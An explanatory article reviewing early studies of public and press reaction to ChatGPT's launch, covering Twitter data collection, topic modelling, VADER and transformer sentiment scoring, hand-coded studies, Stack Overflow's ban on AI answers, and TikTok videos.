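# How the public and the press reacted to ChatGPT's release, according to early social-media studies

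## The launch of ChatGPT and how researchers measured the reaction

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on the web on 30 November 2022 and let anyone with an account use it for free. Within days, people were posting its poems, essays, computer code and mistakes on social media. Researchers began collecting these posts almost immediately, and the first analyses appeared within two weeks.

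Most of those studies used posts from Twitter, which was renamed X in July 2023, to find out what people were saying about ChatGPT and whether they liked it. There were often too many tweets to read, so many teams used software to analyze them, and their results depend heavily on what that software measures. The most common tools measure only the tone of a tweet's wording, which can differ from the writer's opinion of ChatGPT.

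### A research preview

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a "research preview", free for the time being, to gather feedback from users. It was closely related to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that follows written instructions. The company started with a language model from its GPT-3.5 series and trained it further in three steps. First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored well.

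The same post listed ChatGPT's faults. The model "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", could fail a question and then answer a slight rewording of it, was wordy, and would sometimes comply with a harmful request. OpenAI asked users to report bad outputs and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for useful reports. The launch was therefore partly an invitation to test ChatGPT, and a tweet from the first week showing a silly answer may reflect an experiment more than a settled opinion.

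OpenAI's staff had modest expectations for ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the program an "early demo" and "very much a research release" in the launch thread, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduces. Staff bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted in Willison (2023).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that ChatGPT had passed a million users. Entrepreneur India's *Internet Sensation ChatGPT Crosses 1 Million Users In 5 Days* reproduces the start of the tweet. OpenAI's president gave the same figure and said it took five days. This is the company's own count, but OpenAI was in a position to know because people needed an account to use ChatGPT.

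Analysts at the investment bank UBS estimated the other famous figure, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, from Similarweb's web traffic data, as Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. They also estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double December's average. The analysts could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster in twenty years. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years, according to Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps.

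The differences between accounts of the UBS note help to show what the bank counted. The trade outlet Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* gives 123 million, up 116 per cent on the month before, and calls them "active users" in one sentence and "unique visitors" in another. That growth rate implies about 57 million in December, the same figure given in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a summary by a Washington think tank. The 100 million therefore looks like a cautious rounding of an estimate of website visitors. Somebody who looked once out of curiosity counts the same as somebody who came every day, and one person with a phone and a laptop may count twice. Only about one in eight or nine of January's visitors used the site on an average day, which suggests that many came only occasionally.

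The growth was still extraordinary, and the population behind the tweets was changing very quickly, from at least a million people in the first week to roughly a hundred times as many visitors two months later.

### Why Twitter

Twitter posts were short, public by default, and timestamped to the second. In January 2021 the company had opened a free track for academics, who could search the whole public archive and download up to ten million tweets a month through its API (an interface that lets one program request data from another). No other large platform offered comparable access. A research team could collect a dataset within days of hearing about ChatGPT and include tweets from the hour of its launch.

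Researchers kept free access to Twitter's API for only a few months after ChatGPT's release. Twitter announced on 2 February 2023 that it would end free access, and it published paid plans at the end of March. Academics lost their free track over the following months. The cheapest plan for reading tweets in any quantity cost $100 a month and returned at most 10,000 tweets a month. At that rate, collecting one million tweets, an ordinary sample size for this kind of work, would take more than eight years.

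The loss of cheap access to Twitter's data makes the early studies hard to repeat. Twitter's rules had long kept researchers from publishing the text of large collections, so careful teams published lists of tweet identification numbers, which others could use to download the tweets again and check the work. Those lists are now close to useless, and even with access, any tweets since deleted would be missing. A reader who wants to check whether a program labelled the tweets sensibly now depends on the original team having kept its files and being willing to share them.

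### From a search term to a dataset

In a typical study, researchers first choose a word or hashtag, a span of dates and usually a language, and the API returns the tweets that match. A search for "ChatGPT" misses tweets that say "Chat GPT" as two words or "this new AI thing", as well as replies in a long conversation where only the opening tweet named the program. A search by hashtag alone is narrower still. People add #ChatGPT to a tweet so that strangers will find it, and marketers have more reason than most to do that.

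Researchers next remove duplicates. The most obvious are retweets, and removing them changes what the dataset measures. If researchers keep all 20,000 retweets of a single joke, the dataset reflects what people passed on rather than what they wrote. Near-duplicates are harder to remove because spam accounts post the same advertisement with a different link each time.

Researchers also have to filter out bots, which are accounts that post automatically. Some teams use simple rules, such as dropping any account that tweets hundreds of times a day, and others use a program trained to estimate how bot-like an account is. Both methods miss some bots and mistake some people for bots. ChatGPT added a complication because people pasted its answers into their tweets. A tool that scores wording will score the chatbot's cheerful or gloomy language along with the person's own. When a tweet is about a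 screenshot, a text-only tool analyzes the caption and misses the picture.

As a last step, many teams clean the text by converting it to lower case, stripping the punctuation and deleting very common words. This does little harm when finding topics, but it can distort tone scores a lot, because the deleted words often include "not" and "but", and capitals and exclamation marks convey feeling. It is therefore worth checking whether a team scored the tweets before or after cleaning them.

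### Sorting tweets into topics

A topic model is a program that sorts texts into themes without anyone telling it the themes in advance. The older of the two common kinds is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. LDA treats each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached, and each tweet as a mixture of topics. The chance of finding a given word in a given tweet is then a sum over all the topics:

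P(word in tweet) = Σ P(word given topic) × P(topic given tweet)

The program's only input is which words occur in which tweets. It searches for the topics and mixtures that would make those words most probable, and in practice words that often occur together end up in the same topic. One topic might give high probability to "essay", "student" and "teacher", another to "code", "Python" and "bug". The researcher chooses the number of topics beforehand and names them afterwards.

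LDA ignores word order and meaning. It can relate a tweet about "homework" to one about "assignments" only if other tweets link the two words, and such links are often weak because tweets are short.

BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst released in the early 2020s, groups tweets by meaning. A neural language model converts each tweet into a long list of numbers. Tweets with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the homework tweet and the assignments tweet are now close together. The program compresses these lists, looks for dense clusters among them, and describes each cluster by the words that are frequent inside it and rare outside. By default each tweet belongs to at most one topic, whereas LDA allows a mixture, and tweets outside the dense clusters stay unassigned. These unassigned tweets can be a large part of the data, so the meaning of a statement such as "a fifth of tweets concerned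 education" depends on whether it refers to all tweets or only to those assigned to a topic.

With either method, researchers use their own judgement to name the topics. One team might label a topic "cheating" and another might label it "education", and the two papers would then seem to disagree about what worried people. Topics also don't show attitude, so researchers have to label the tweets a second time to learn whether people who tweeted about schools were pleased or alarmed.

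### Three ways to label tone

Most studies label sentiment, meaning whether a post's wording is positive, neutral or negative, regardless of its subject. Stance is whether the writer is for or against a named target, here ChatGPT. For example, "I'm so sad that ChatGPT is down again" has negative sentiment but a favorable stance toward ChatGPT.

The oldest method is hand coding, in which people read the posts and assign labels by agreed rules. Two or more coders usually label the same posts separately so the team can check how often they agree. Human readers can understand jokes, and they can code stance as easily as sentiment if the rules include it. But hand coding is slow, so samples usually contain only hundreds or a few thousand posts.

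A transformer classifier is a neural language model that first learns general patterns of language from a very large body of text, then learns from posts labelled by people which patterns go with which label. For a new tweet, it gives the probabilities that the tweet is positive, neutral or negative. Because it processes each word in the context of the words around it, it can treat "sick" in "this is sick" differently from "sick" in "my dog is sick". It can only predict the kind of label used in its training examples, such as sentiment. Ready-made classifiers from before December 2022 had not been trained on any labelled posts about ChatGPT.

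VADER, the third option, needs no training. It looks words up in a list of fixed sentiment values, adds the values and applies a few rules. It is popular largely because it is free, runs on a laptop and always gives the same text the same score.

To judge any of these programs, researchers compare its labels with a set of trusted ones, normally made by people, and report an F1 score. Suppose 100 tweets in a sample of 1,000 are truly negative, and a program labels 50 tweets negative and is right about 45 of them. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 0.90. Its recall is 45 out of 100, or 0.45, because it missed 55 of the negative tweets. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.60. The formula pulls the result towards the lower of the two figures, so a program needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1. Accuracy, the share of all tweets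 labelled correctly, falls much less when a program misses negative tweets. This program made 60 mistakes in 1,000 tweets, so it is 94 per cent accurate, and one that never used the label "negative" would still be 90 per cent accurate.

### How VADER reaches a score

In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) began with more than 9,000 words, emoticons, acronyms and slang terms. Ten paid raters scored each term, out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept the terms that had a nonzero average score and on which the raters roughly agreed. The resulting dictionary has 7,517 entries, rather more of them negative than positive, according to sentibank's *VADER*, the documentation from a collection of dictionaries. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1, "sucks" −1.5 and "horrible" −2.5.

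The rules came from close reading of 800 strongly worded tweets, followed by an experiment. Hutto and Gilbert wrote variants of the same tweet, with and without an exclamation mark or capital letters, and asked 30 raters how intense each one was. A single exclamation mark added 0.29 points on average and capitals added 0.73, and the program uses similar figures. According to *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, the version in NLTK, a free language toolkit for Python, multiplies a word's value by −0.74 if a negation comes shortly before it, so "not great" scores about −2.3. "Extremely" or "very" strengthens the word that follows. If a tweet contains "but", the program halves the values before it and increases those after it by 50%.

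After these adjustments it adds everything up to a total, s, and converts the total to a score between −1 and +1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

The formula compresses large totals. "Great" alone gives 3.1 / √(9.61 + 15), or 0.62, and a second "great" raises the score only to 0.85. Hutto and Gilbert counted scores above 0.05 as positive, scores below −0.05 as negative and the rest as neutral. A total of 0.2 is enough to count as positive, so almost any tweet with a word from the list gets a positive or negative label unless its words cancel out. A documentation page for the program, vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, gives cutoffs of ±0.5 instead. A tweet then needs a total of more than 2.2 to count as positive, and "good" on its own (0.44) is neutral. Two teams using different cutoffs could score the same tweets with the same program and publish quite different shares of positive opinion.

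In its authors' own test on 4,200 tweets, VADER reached an F1 score of 0.96 against the average judgement of 20 raters, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. VADER can outperform individuals on this measure because averaging smooths out each rater's quirks. But the raters were judging the tone of general tweets collected by 2014, and the researchers had written some 200 of the test tweets themselves to exercise VADER's rules. The score therefore doesn't show how well VADER detects opinions of ChatGPT, which appeared eight years later. Measuring that requires tests on tweets about ChatGPT.

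### Two tweets about a ban

Several school systems, New York City's among them, restricted ChatGPT in the weeks after the launch, and people argued about it on Twitter. Take two invented tweets. The first reports a ban and sides with it:

> Our school has #banned ChatGPT over #cheating. The essays it wrote were horrible.

The second attacks the ban:

> Our school has #banned ChatGPT over #cheating. The new policy is horrible.

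The NLTK version of VADER does not score words inside hashtags, such as "#banned" and "#cheating". The only word it scores in each tweet is "horrible", at −2.5, so both tweets get −2.5 / √(6.25 + 15), or −0.54. VADER therefore labels them equally negative, although one writer is against ChatGPT and the other is annoyed at losing access to it.

More wording from the second writer does not settle the matter. The table keeps the opening sentence and changes what follows.

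| What follows the opening sentence | Total s | Score | Label at ±0.05 | Stance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0.00 | neutral | unclear |
| The essays it wrote were horrible. | −2.5 | −0.54 | negative | against |
| The new policy is horrible. | −2.5 | −0.54 | negative | probably for |
| ChatGPT is great but the policy is horrible. | −2.2 | −0.49 | negative | for |
| The policy is horrible but ChatGPT is great. | 3.4 | 0.66 | positive | for |

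The last two rows express the same opinion in a different order, and the rule about "but" makes one tweet negative and the other positive.

Removing the hash marks to get hashtags scored, as the toolkit's notes suggest, would not help. "Banned" and "cheating" are unpleasant words, and if the list gives them negative values, those values count toward both totals. A plain report of the ban would then also score as negative, even if its writer had no opinion about it.

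A human coder would do better here, though not perfectly. Someone who calls the policy horrible may dislike school bans in general and have no interest in chatbots, which is why the table includes the word "probably".

These mistakes all skew the score in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over a large sample. When schools ban ChatGPT, more people tweet about bans and cheating, and the average score falls whether they support the bans or oppose them. A drop in average sentiment in January 2023 could therefore mean that people liked ChatGPT less, or only that they were discussing a more negative topic. To tell which, a researcher has to label each tweet's stance, or at least compare tweets on the same topic from one month to the next.

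## Posts read and coded by people

Some teams read the posts themselves because a person can usually tell an attack on ChatGPT from an attack on a school's ban, which VADER can't do. The earliest team, five computer scientists at the University of Adelaide, put its results online on 12 December 2022, twelve days after the launch. In *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) sorted tweets into nine topics and coded 900 of them by hand.

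### Nine topics from three days of tweets

Haque and colleagues collected about 18,000 English tweets containing the word "ChatGPT" from 5 to 7 December. Removing retweets and duplicates left 10,732. To prepare the text for the topic model, LDA, they deleted common words as well as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "AI", because words that appear almost everywhere do not help distinguish topics.

To choose the number of topics, the team tried values from 5 to 60 and calculated a coherence score for each. The score estimates how easily a person could make sense of the topics. Scores were relatively high for 9 to 12 topics, so the researchers read 15 random tweets per topic at each of those settings and chose nine. They then named the topics by looking at the top 20 words and 30 random tweets in each.

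The researchers first tried labelling sentiment automatically with NLTK, the Python toolkit that also contains a version of VADER. They dropped these labels after checking them, because the software had marked some tweets negative that weighed good points against bad ones, and it could not take into account the screenshots attached to many tweets. They then drew 100 random tweets from each topic and read them with their images. For each topic, two of the five researchers labelled every tweet positive, negative or neutral, wrote a short note on its point, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

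| Topic | What people tweeted about | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and creativity | poems, jokes, mixed-up film scenes | 92 | at most 8 |
| Language ability | how human the text sounded | 83 | 14 |
| Software development | writing and debugging code | 81 | 6 |
| Chatbot intelligence | the power and dangers of AI | 78 | 20 |
| Business | pitches, plans, customer service | 75 | 5 |
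| Careers | new opportunities and lost jobs | 75 | 16 |
| Search engines | ChatGPT as a rival to Google | 54 | 15 |
| Education | essays, lesson plans, cheating | 52 | 32 |
| Question-and-answer testing | checking whether its answers were right | 38 | 22 |

The remaining tweets were neutral. They made up only 2% of tweets on chatbot intelligence and 3% on language ability, but 31% on search engines and 40% on question-and-answer testing.

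### How positive was "overwhelmingly positive"?

Haque and colleagues concluded that early users showed "overwhelming excitement and limited concerns". They gave no overall share of positive tweets. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (Karanouh, 2023), a study of news headlines, cites them as finding that 83% of tweets were positive, but that figure is for language ability alone and is the second highest of the nine results.

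Across the nine topics, the average positive share is about 70% and the average negative share is about 15%, so positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by between four and five to one. These averages give every topic equal weight, even though some topics had more tweets than others. Careers, the largest topic, was 75% positive, which is close to the average, but question-and-answer testing, the third largest, was only 38% positive. An average that counted every tweet equally could therefore be somewhat below 70%.

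Chance also matters with samples of this size. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a random sample of n tweets is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of 75% in 100 tweets, this gives a margin of 8.5 percentage points either way. Another sample could therefore easily have reversed the order of the topics between 75% and 83%. But the 54-point gap between entertainment and question-and-answer testing is certainly not due to chance. A sample of 100 can also miss a worry altogether. If one in a hundred tweets on a topic raised it, the chance that none of the 100 sampled tweets would mention it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

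The large differences between topics follow a fairly clear pattern. People were happiest when the output didn't need to be true, as with a poem about a stolen ham. They were much less satisfied when they used ChatGPT to look something up or to check what it knew. They were also happy with it for software, where mistakes matter, probably because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. In one of the sample tweets on software, a user drew roughly this distinction, finding ChatGPT good at simple logic and bad at code that relies on outside libraries, which change over time.

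Part of this pattern may come from the topic model, however, because some of the words LDA uses to group tweets are themselves positive or negative. The top ten words for entertainment include "love", "fun" and "funny", while those for question-and-answer testing include "wrong". A cheerful tweet about a physics question was therefore more likely to be grouped with entertainment, and a disappointed one with testing, which exaggerates the differences in tone between topics.

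Differences between coders could also have widened the gaps between topics. All five researchers labelled posts in pairs, so different pairs must have handled different topics. Haque and colleagues don't report how often the two coders in a pair agreed before discussing their labels. One pair may have used "neutral" more freely than another, which would help explain why the neutral share ranges from 2% to 40% across topics.

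### What the labels covered

The coding rules covered tweets that were positive, negative, mixed or unclear, but had no separate category for tweets that expressed no opinion, which were common in the first weeks. One example in the paper is a request for a Shakespearean scene in which Chandler, from the sitcom *Friends*, accuses Joey of stealing his banana. The writer gives no opinion of ChatGPT, though a human reader can see that the writer is having fun and won't be misled by "accuses" and "stealing", which belong to the plot. Since 92% of the entertainment tweets were labelled positive, the coders must often have counted playing with ChatGPT as liking it. Haque and colleagues also noticed that these posts got a lot of engagement on Twitter and took that as a sign that people had received the output well, but engagement shows how the audience reacted, not what the writer thought.

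Tweets about careers often expressed both admiration and fear, and a single scale from negative to positive can't record both. The paper gives "#ChatGPT ready to replace Product Managers..." as an example of negative sentiment because people feared for their jobs. The writer may have shared that fear, or may have been boasting about the technology. Another tweet, also listed as negative, predicts turmoil in the IT industry because ChatGPT can do in seconds what takes people weeks, so its writer clearly thought ChatGPT worked.

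The notes that coders wrote beside each label keep some of the detail that the scale leaves out. They show that people who disliked ChatGPT's answers complained both that the answers were wrong and that nothing in the tone signaled the error. "The scary part was just how confidently incorrect it was," one person wrote. An automatic score for that tweet would be negative, but it would not show that a less confident wrong answer would have bothered the writer less.

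Haque and colleagues call everyone in their sample an "early adopter", although the only requirement was to have tweeted the keyword in English. A journalist reporting on ChatGPT would qualify, and so would someone who had read about it but never tried it. Among people who listed an occupation, software practitioners, academics and students were the most common. The claim about disruption in the paper's title comes from a programmer's tweet, and the sample includes many programmers. But programmers also ran the first big website to ban ChatGPT's answers, in the same week.

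### Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT's answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's technical questions for free. Readers vote the best answers to the top. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, people were pasting large numbers of its answers into the site, and the moderators, who are volunteers elected by users, announced a temporary ban on the practice.

Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* gives Stack Overflow's reasons for the ban. ChatGPT's answers were wrong too often, but they "typically look like they might be good", and anyone could produce them with almost no effort. Many people posted them without the knowledge or willingness to check them. Users who broke the ban would face sanctions "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

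The moderators' problem was mostly the labour of checking answers. An ordinary bad answer takes its author some time to write, which limits how many there are, and it often looks bad. ChatGPT could write one in seconds, and an expert might need several minutes to find the error. A site that depends on unpaid experts cannot keep up with that. The ban is therefore compatible with the 81% of software tweets that were positive, because a programmer who asks ChatGPT for code can test it, while a visitor to Stack Overflow comes for an answer that somebody knowledgeable has already vouched for.

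News of the ban reached Twitter while Haque and colleagues were collecting their tweets, and it appears in their results. "StackOverflow" is among the top ten words of the search-engine topic. They report under question-and-answer testing that some people mentioned the ban to justify their distrust. One sample tweet reads like a news item about the ban and includes the phrase "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", which comes from OpenAI's launch post. The tweet about the "scary part" opens with a sentence that follows the moderators' announcement almost word for word, including "the primary problem" and "a high rate of being incorrect".

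At least some of the criticism in this topic was one group's judgement that others repeated. The researchers had removed retweets and duplicates, but this does not remove tweets that repeat an announcement in slightly different words. With only three days of tweets, a single piece of news can take up a good part of a topic. It is impossible to know from this sample whether the negative share would have been 22% in a week without a ban.

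### What became of the ban

Stack Overflow's temporary ban on AI-written answers lasted, but only after a dispute between the company and its moderators. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) studied the dispute through 2,070 messages from the site's policy forum and 14 interviews with users, moderators and former staff. In late May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing answers just because AI had written them, except in narrow circumstances. It sent moderators private instructions on 29 May and published a different version the next day. In early June many moderators went on strike, and spam and unreviewed posts piled up.

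Wu and colleagues argue that the strike was not mainly a protest against AI. Their interviewees talked about years of decisions made without them, and above all about 2019, when the company dismissed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought that the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015. The moderators said publicly that they were not acting out of "a general hatred towards AI". The interviews are recollections from the 14 people who agreed to take part, out of 195 contacted, but the messages from the time support their account.

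The two sides reached an agreement at the start of August. DevClass, a news site for software developers, reported that moderators could again remove a post if it showed one strong sign or several weaker signs of coming from a GPT model. The ban was still in force when the company later tested AI-written answers on three of its smaller sites, for crafts, Raspberry Pi computers and user experience. Those answers stayed hidden until experienced users approved them, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*. By then Stack Overflow's help page also gave a new reason for the ban, which was that anyone who wanted an AI's answer could easily get one elsewhere. Unlike the reason from December 2022, this one would hold even if the AI's answers were always right.

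Economists and information researchers have since tried to measure what such bans did, with results that seem to conflict. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum that had no such ban. After the ban, people on Stack Overflow posted fewer questions and answers, but their answers were longer and more complex and received more upvotes. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared sites across the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. It found that bans led people to ask more questions and reduced the proportion that got a satisfactory answer in good time. Both effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

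Both findings can be right. Stack Overflow's ban came less than a week after ChatGPT's launch, so a drop in questions after the ban could be due to either event. Comparing the site with Reddit removes the effect of the launch only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites equally. If programmers were especially likely to ask ChatGPT the kind of question they would have posted on Stack Overflow, the apparent effect of the ban would actually be an effect of ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues' finding of no effect on technical sites makes that explanation more likely.

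Programmers did take their questions elsewhere. They asked 109,120 on Stack Overflow in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026), which uses figures from the site's public database. The monthly total had already fallen by almost half between its peak in March 2014 and ChatGPT's launch, so the chatbot sped up an existing decline. Much of the later fall came after far better models had replaced the one people were tweeting about in 2022. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company replies that the critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge".

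### A hundred TikTok videos

ChatGPT's wrong answers hardly came up on TikTok, a short-video platform with a much younger audience. For *Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes*, Haensch, Herklotz and colleagues (2023), four statisticians at LMU Munich, watched the 100 most-liked English videos with the hashtag #chatgpt. They collected the videos on 7 February 2023, after going through 173 and discarding those in other languages or on other subjects. The 100 videos had about 250 million views, nearly a fifth of all views under the hashtag.

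The team chose videos over a survey because a good survey takes months to prepare, and because students might not admit to using ChatGPT while many people were talking about cheating.

Two of the researchers watched about 20 videos each to work out a set of categories. One then coded all 100, and another independently coded a random 54. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

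kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Haensch and colleagues got 0.896. If they calculated it on the six main categories, chance agreement would have been about 34%, and 0.896 would mean the coders agreed on roughly 50 of the 54 videos. That is very good agreement, and it makes the category counts more trustworthy than counts based on unchecked labels.

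They classed 53 of the videos as promotional, meaning that the videos showed how to use ChatGPT or presented it favorably. Twelve were critical, 18 were comedy, 10 speculated about the future of society, 5 listed AI tools and 2 were about making money.

Of those twelve critical videos, six warned students that software could detect text written by ChatGPT. Two complained that OpenAI's content filters were too strict, one complained that the servers had crashed, and two recommended a rival product as better at essays. Only one was about ChatGPT getting something wrong. The other eleven voiced the complaints of people who wanted to use ChatGPT, or something like it, and met an obstacle. A count of positive and negative videos would have grouped these eleven with the sceptics.

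Nine of the promotional videos showed how to fool the detectors, usually by running ChatGPT's text through a rewording program such as Quillbot. A topic model might well have grouped these with the warnings about getting caught, since both mention detectors, essays and teachers, but a person watching them can tell the instructions from the warnings.

Haensch and colleagues were most troubled that only one of the hundred videos dealt with wrong answers, although thirteen recommended ChatGPT for writing essays or answering questions. Academics were writing at length about its tendency to make things up. Noticing that kind of gap takes a reader with some knowledge of the subject, because a topic model can only pick up words that are in the text.

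The gap between promotional and critical videos may not extend beyond this sample. The team picked the videos with the most likes, and cheerful demonstrations of a useful trick tend to get likes. Thousands of less popular videos could have contained warnings. The critical videos in the sample averaged about 312,000 likes each, against 213,000 for the promotional ones, but there were only twelve critical videos and the difference was not statistically significant. Promotional videos reached far more people in total because there were more than four times as many.

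Despite its title, the study also provides little evidence of what students thought. The researchers did not establish who had made the videos, and a view shows only that somebody watched. They documented what TikTok was showing a large number of young people about ChatGPT in the winter of 2023, and very little of it gave them a reason to check its answers.

### Mixed views of ChatGPT in education

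Hadi Mogavi, Deng and colleagues (2023) did a larger study, *ChatGPT in education*, for which they coded 6,000 pieces of text from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and LinkedIn, about 150,000 words in all. They built their categories from the posts as they read them. The people posting included teachers, students, parents and researchers, and some whose role was unclear. Higher education was the most common setting, at 24% of the material, followed by schools at 22% and practical skills at 15%.

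The hand-coded results look much less enthusiastic than those from the first week. About 31% of users reported only positive experiences, 17% only negative ones, 37% had mixed feelings and 15% were neutral. In the Adelaide team's sample of education tweets, 52% were positive. These figures are closer to the first week's than they seem, so they don't necessarily show that opinion had soured by 2023.

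| | Haque and colleagues, education tweets | Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, four platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 52% | 31% |
| Negative only | 32% | 17% |
| Mixed or neutral | 16% | 52% |
| Positive share of the one-sided posts | 62% | 64% |

Among people who took a side, the balance was practically the same in both studies. Nearly all of the difference is in the share of mixed posts. Perhaps people had more mixed feelings after several months of trying ChatGPT in class. Or the coders may have differed in how much doubt a favourable post could contain before they called it mixed. The platforms could matter too, since Reddit and LinkedIn leave more room to express doubts than Twitter does, though the average text in the larger study was only 25 words, about the length of a tweet.

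The themes in the posts are another reason to be careful with the word "negative". Hadi Mogavi and colleagues found that 73% of the discussion touched on productivity, 63% on efficiency and 49% on ethics, with many posts touching on more than one. If these percentages have the same base as those for attitudes, at least 64% of the posts that raised ethics were not purely negative. Many people who brought up cheating or privacy apparently still saw something good in ChatGPT, or at least did not condemn it.

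With 6,000 pieces of text, the margin of error is only about one percentage point, so chance is hardly an issue, unlike with samples of 100. But a larger sample doesn't correct bias in who ends up in the data. For example, both studies miss anyone who tried ChatGPT for a lesson plan, found it mildly useful and never posted about it.

The two studies also can't show whether views of ChatGPT in education really became more mixed, because one covers three days and the other reports a single set of percentages for its whole collection. Researchers would need to apply the same coding rules consistently to posts from every month. That is a great deal of work when pairs of people read the tweets, and most researchers who wanted to follow opinion over time used software instead.

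## Tweets scored by software

Two research teams collected tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT, labelled their sentiment with the same program and reported opposite trends. A team at Bielefeld University in Germany found that enthusiasm slipped during ChatGPT's first ten weeks, while a team in Indianapolis found that negativity shrank over its first six months. Each team had more than 300,000 tweets, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

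### Fading enthusiasm or fading negativity

*ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months* (Leiter, Zhang and colleagues at Bielefeld, 2023) covers 334,808 tweets posted by 168,111 accounts between 30 November 2022 and 9 February 2023. About two thirds were in English, and the team machine-translated the rest. They then classified the tweets with XLM-T, a transformer model trained on 198 million tweets and a smaller set labelled for sentiment. It labelled 30% of the tweets positive, 52% neutral and 18% negative.

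To follow the trend, they counted each negative tweet as 0, each neutral tweet as 1 and each positive tweet as 2, and averaged the values by week. On this scale,

average = 1 + share positive − share negative

The average sentiment score rose during December, peaked at about 1.15 around New Year and then fell to about 1.10. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by 15 percentage points at the peak and by 10 at the low point. The share of negative tweets barely changed during the fall, as neutral tweets replaced positive ones. Leiter and colleagues suggest that people were becoming more rational about ChatGPT after the initial hype.

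The team also sorted the tweets by emotion with a second classifier. It found no emotion in about 70% of them, joy in 17.6% and surprise in 9.8%. Among the tweets with some emotion, joy became less common over the ten weeks and surprise more common, though joy recovered a little after each of OpenAI's updates. The surprise figures are doubtful because the classifier tended to label any sentence with a question mark as surprise. When the team read 20 of these tweets, they agreed with the label on only 12. The fear label was also ambiguous because it covered some tweets that were close to admiration. Of 18 fearful tweets about ChatGPT that the team read, nine found it scary because it was so capable.

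*Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) used a public collection of 462,980 tweets from 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023. Removing duplicates, advertisements and tweets from very active accounts left 314,645. The sentiment model XLM-T labelled 35% of these positive, 46% neutral and 19% negative. From December to June, the negative share fell from 21.75% to 13.94%, while the positive share rose slightly, from 35.79% to 37.97%.

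Converted to the Bielefeld scale, the December figure is 1.14 and the June figure is 1.24. The December figure is almost the same as the Bielefeld team's peak of 1.15, so the two teams agree about sentiment at the end of ChatGPT's first month. They also agree that the neutral share of tweets grew afterwards, but they differ over whether neutral tweets replaced positive or negative ones.

### How often the labels were right

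A fall from 1.15 to 1.10 is much too large to be sampling error, since an average week contained more than 30,000 tweets. But it is small compared with the number of mistakes the classifier makes.

Leiter and colleagues report an English F1 score of 71% for XLM-T, measured on a general benchmark that contains no tweets about ChatGPT. To check the labels on their own data, they read 20 tweets XLM-T had labeled positive and 20 it had labeled negative, and disagreed with nine of the 40 labels. Most of those nine tweets were neutral. With so few tweets, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 35%. The sample also left out tweets labeled neutral, which made up more than half of the data, so the check doesn't measure how many opinions the classifier missed.

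The Bielefeld team argued that errors might cancel out in the totals. The best evidence on this comes from Koonchanok and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 random tweets from their collection by hand and tested three programs on them. They averaged each program's recall for positive, neutral and negative tweets, so a program could not score well just by getting the most common label right. Random guessing scores about 33 out of 100. VADER scored 51.0 at best, XLM-T scored 67.6, and Twitter-roBERTa, a similar classifier trained only on English tweets, scored 65.9. VADER therefore covered about a quarter of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and XLM-T about half.

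In this test, XLM-T labelled more tweets positive and fewer negative than the human labellers did, and Twitter-roBERTa was biased even further in the same direction. Both teams' published figures therefore probably make the reaction look somewhat more positive than it was. A constant bias would not create a false trend, but the bias may have varied, because a program can be more accurate on some subjects than others and the subjects changed from month to month.

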